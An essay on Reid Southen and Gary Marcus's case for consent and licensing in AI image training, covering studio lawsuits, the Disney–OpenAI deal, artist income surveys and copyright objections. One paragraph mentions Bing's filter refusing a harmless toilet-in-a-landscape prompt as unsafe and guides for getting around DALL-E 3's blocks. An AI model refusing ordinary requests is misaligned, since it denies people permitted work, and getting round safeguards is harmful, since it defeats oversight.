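At the end of their article, Marcus and Southen say they hope developers will document their data sources more carefully, train only on properly licensed work, include artists' work only with their consent, and pay them. Consent and payment are separate demands, because a company could pay every illustrator without asking, and an illustrator who didn't want to take part would still have a complaint. They write that "no creator's work should ever be used for commercial training without consent".

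Marcus and Southen want disclosure partly for the sake of users. Someone who asks for a plumber and gets Mario can see the problem and throw the picture away. But an X user they quote pointed out that nobody would recognise a little-known wildlife photographer's shot of an otter leaping out of the water, so a person could publish a near copy without knowing it. This example is weaker than it looks because models seldom memorise little-known pictures, as a reader objected under the article. In their other, more plausible example, someone asked for a man smoking in the style of the sixties and used the result in a video, unaware that it was nearly identical to a Getty photograph of Paul McCartney. An image search would at least have linked to the source.

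They write that, until the technology improves, licensed training is "the only ethical solution". That would change, they say, with either a reliable way to report which works a picture drew on or a filter that automatically blocked the vast majority of infringing results. Neither existed when they wrote. A neural network keeps no record linking a new picture to particular old ones. Filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, as when Bing refused "a toilet in a desolate sun baked landscape" as unsafe, and guides online explained how to get around DALL-E 3's blocks.

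This doesn't quite fit their rule on consent. If a good enough filter removed the need for licences, companies could sometimes train without asking. Yet elsewhere in the article they write that filters "should in no case be understood as a complete solution", because blocking a picture does nothing about the unconsented training behind it. That position is stronger and closer to Southen's original objection to image generators. A perfect filter would not help an illustrator if a company had trained a model on their work but the model never reproduced it.

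Marcus and Southen accept that licensing would cost money and that the resulting models might be worse. They say they hope for software with "great power as an artistic tool" that doesn't exploit artists who never agreed to take part, and they are not asking for an end to image generators. They offer music as an example to follow. Courts shut down Napster, a service for sharing songs without payment, and licensed streaming replaced it. They add that artists got a much smaller cut than they would like. They do not say what a licence for training should cost or who would collect the money.

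### The studios as allies

Southen told Plunkett that the studios' case against Midjourney was really strong, though he said he was no expert and had not yet read all of it. He also said it was no secret that the studios were pursuing AI themselves. He hoped that suing AI companies would teach the studios something about the wider issues, especially once they saw how many people supported the lawsuits and did not want AI in their entertainment. "Right now, I'll take all the allies we can get in this fight," he said.

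Southen doubted that a studio could avoid the consent problem by training only on films it owns. Large, versatile models need billions of high-quality images, he said, so the studio would still have to start from a base model that someone else had trained on general pictures, and such models "generally aren't clean". The studio would then have to license everything or risk being sued. He allowed that Disney might own enough to make a decent model.

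The arithmetic mostly supports him. A two-hour film has about 170,000 frames, so a thousand films would supply 170 million, but most frames are nearly identical to the ones before and after them. Still, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes compulsory licensing for AI training, notes in Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* that the stock photography company Getty Images built a generator from its own library. Getty owns hundreds of millions of images, which show a much wider range of things than a film studio's images are likely to.

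Southen took some comfort from the US Copyright Office's position that AI outputs are not eligible for copyright, because it means studios will have to keep some people involved. This probably protects jobs on the finished film better than jobs in concept art. A studio needs to own what appears on screen, but it could use a generated picture as a rough guide and have other people design and build the real thing.

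Six months after the interview, Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI, whose generator Marcus and Southen had also tested. The agreement would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. The deal included a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and Disney also planned to give its employees ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Bob Iger says Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an 'opportunity'*, quoted Iger, then Disney's chief executive, as saying "We'd rather participate than be disrupted by it". Creative Bloq's *Has Disney sold its soul in deal with OpenAI's Sora?* concluded that Disney had never objected to AI itself and had been waiting for a deal that benefited it.

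The agreement meets one of Southen's demands, because OpenAI got permission from the owner, Disney. But Disney did not need to ask the artists who designed the characters. This suggests that these allies may help him get AI companies to license work from its owners, without giving the artists who made it a say.

### Work and income

Southen expects AI to displace artists "regardless of how the lawsuits play out". He told Plunkett that his income had fallen by more than half in two years, which was worse than the first year of Covid, when film work all but stopped. He worried that the work might never return to its old level, or that people would not value it the same way.

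He gave no figures and no breakdown of the jobs he had lost. The two years before June 2025 include most of the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, which halted much of American production for months. One person's income isn't enough to distinguish the effect of AI from that of the strikes or ordinary bad luck in freelance work.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) gives a broader picture, though not a neutral one. The survey covered 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited 35 through a convention and trusted contacts, and 343 online, where they required evidence such as a portfolio. About three quarters of those who answered the question made their living mainly from art.

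Eighty per cent of respondents believed they were competing with generative AI. Ninety per cent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54 per cent said it had reduced their income, and 43 per cent were neutral on that question. Many others therefore report a loss, as Southen does, but the published results do not give the size of anyone's loss, so they cannot show whether a fall of more than half is typical. One painter and illustrator described a change of mind much like his, having tried Midjourney in its test phase and stopped on learning where the pictures came from.

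Jiang and colleagues are open about the survey's weaknesses. Most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, and the invitation told them that the study concerned AI's effects on their work, which probably attracted people with strong complaints. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited largely through artists in his own social network. The finding that 99 per cent of the sample dislikes generative AI therefore partly reflects who answered. The survey also records what artists believe AI has done to their careers rather than measuring its effects directly.

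By August 2026 the argument had reached film concept art. Fans suspected generative AI in the art book for *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*, where taxis and buildings in a picture of New York merged. According to Gizmodo's *"Spider-Man: Brand New Day" Is Caught In a Tangled AI Web*, others thought Photoshop was the cause. They may be right, since concept artists often paste photographs together to save time, which can leave the same sort of muddle. Foley (2026), in *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy*, nevertheless called the Spider-Man case the tip of the iceberg. Suspicion also makes extra work for artists who don't use AI. One respondent to Jiang and colleagues now records the making of most pieces as proof in case of an accusation.

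Southen's role has shifted towards explaining AI to other artists. The illustration conference ICON13 gave him twenty minutes on its main stage on 17 July 2026 for a talk called "Resistance and Optimism In The Face of AI". According to the programme, he would explain how AI works, ask whether it plagiarises by default, and cover the lawsuits, the studios' reactions, public opinion and what listeners could do themselves. The talk's stated goal was to give illustrators enough information to discuss AI and to leave them more optimistic. He had sounded less cheerful when he spoke to Plunkett a year earlier.

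### Is copyright the right remedy?

Some of the most serious objections to Southen's proposals come from people who share his concern for artists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the legal scholars James Parker and Jake Goldenfein respond to artists' campaigns in general and do not mention him, but their arguments apply to much of what he asks for.

The foundation argues that a right to license training would mostly enrich companies that already own large catalogues. It says artists have so little bargaining power that giving them new rights is like giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. It cites the music industry, where Google reportedly paid more than $400 million to a single label and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 per cent of the company, but labels often fail to share such payments with musicians. This is a problem for Marcus and Southen,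 who hold up streaming as the example to follow.

Parker and Goldenfein (2025) argue in *Labor not property* that companies build music generators largely to avoid paying royalties, so they will only buy licences that cost less than the royalties they replace. The same should hold for pictures. If a studio uses a generator to save money on concept artists, the licence fees included in the generator's price must be lower than the artists' wages, so they can't make up for the lost work.

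Southen's own career strengthens the objection, because studios normally own designs like his. A developer that wanted to train on the control room from *The Hunger Games* would ask and pay the studio. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, similarly argues that in legal systems that give artists a personal right to credit for their work, employers often get around that right by contract. The essay concludes that copyright is a poor way to get money to artists, not that they should go unpaid.

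Parker and Goldenfein would rather treat art as labour. They suggest a basic income for artists, funded partly by AI companies and managed by a public body, and point to existing support in France, Ireland and Norway. This would reach artists who own nothing they could license, but it would also pay artists for training that some of them object to. An illustrator who owns her pictures and doesn't want a company to train on them needs a right to refuse, which a basic income doesn't give her. This seems to be the best reply on Southen's behalf, and it applies to his personal work and to the work of the many illustrators who keep their copyrights.

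Parker and Goldenfein also worry that artists who win on copyright will turn shared styles and genres into private property. This is a stronger objection to requiring consent for all training, including training that never leads to a copy, than to a complaint about a near copy of a *Dune* frame, which reproduces a particular picture and not a style.

Organising as workers is also hard. Only 12 per cent of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues belonged to a union or similar body, although 38 per cent worked in industries that had one. Freelancers in the United States lack employees' legal right to bargain collectively. Film is better placed than most fields because unions already represent many of its artists. Weak bargaining power elsewhere is a reason to strengthen it, and does not make copyright worthless in the meantime. A reader made a similar argument in a comment on the foundation's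 Techdirt article.

Copyright may be protecting some jobs for now. Survey respondents said that some clients had told them not to use AI, partly out of worry over who owned the results. The licensing Southen wants would ease that worry. Studios could then use a generator with a clear conscience and much less legal risk, and they would have one less reason to hire concept artists. Southen has not claimed that licensing would save those jobs. In the interview he offered no remedy for their loss and said only that it was imperative to keep discussing it.
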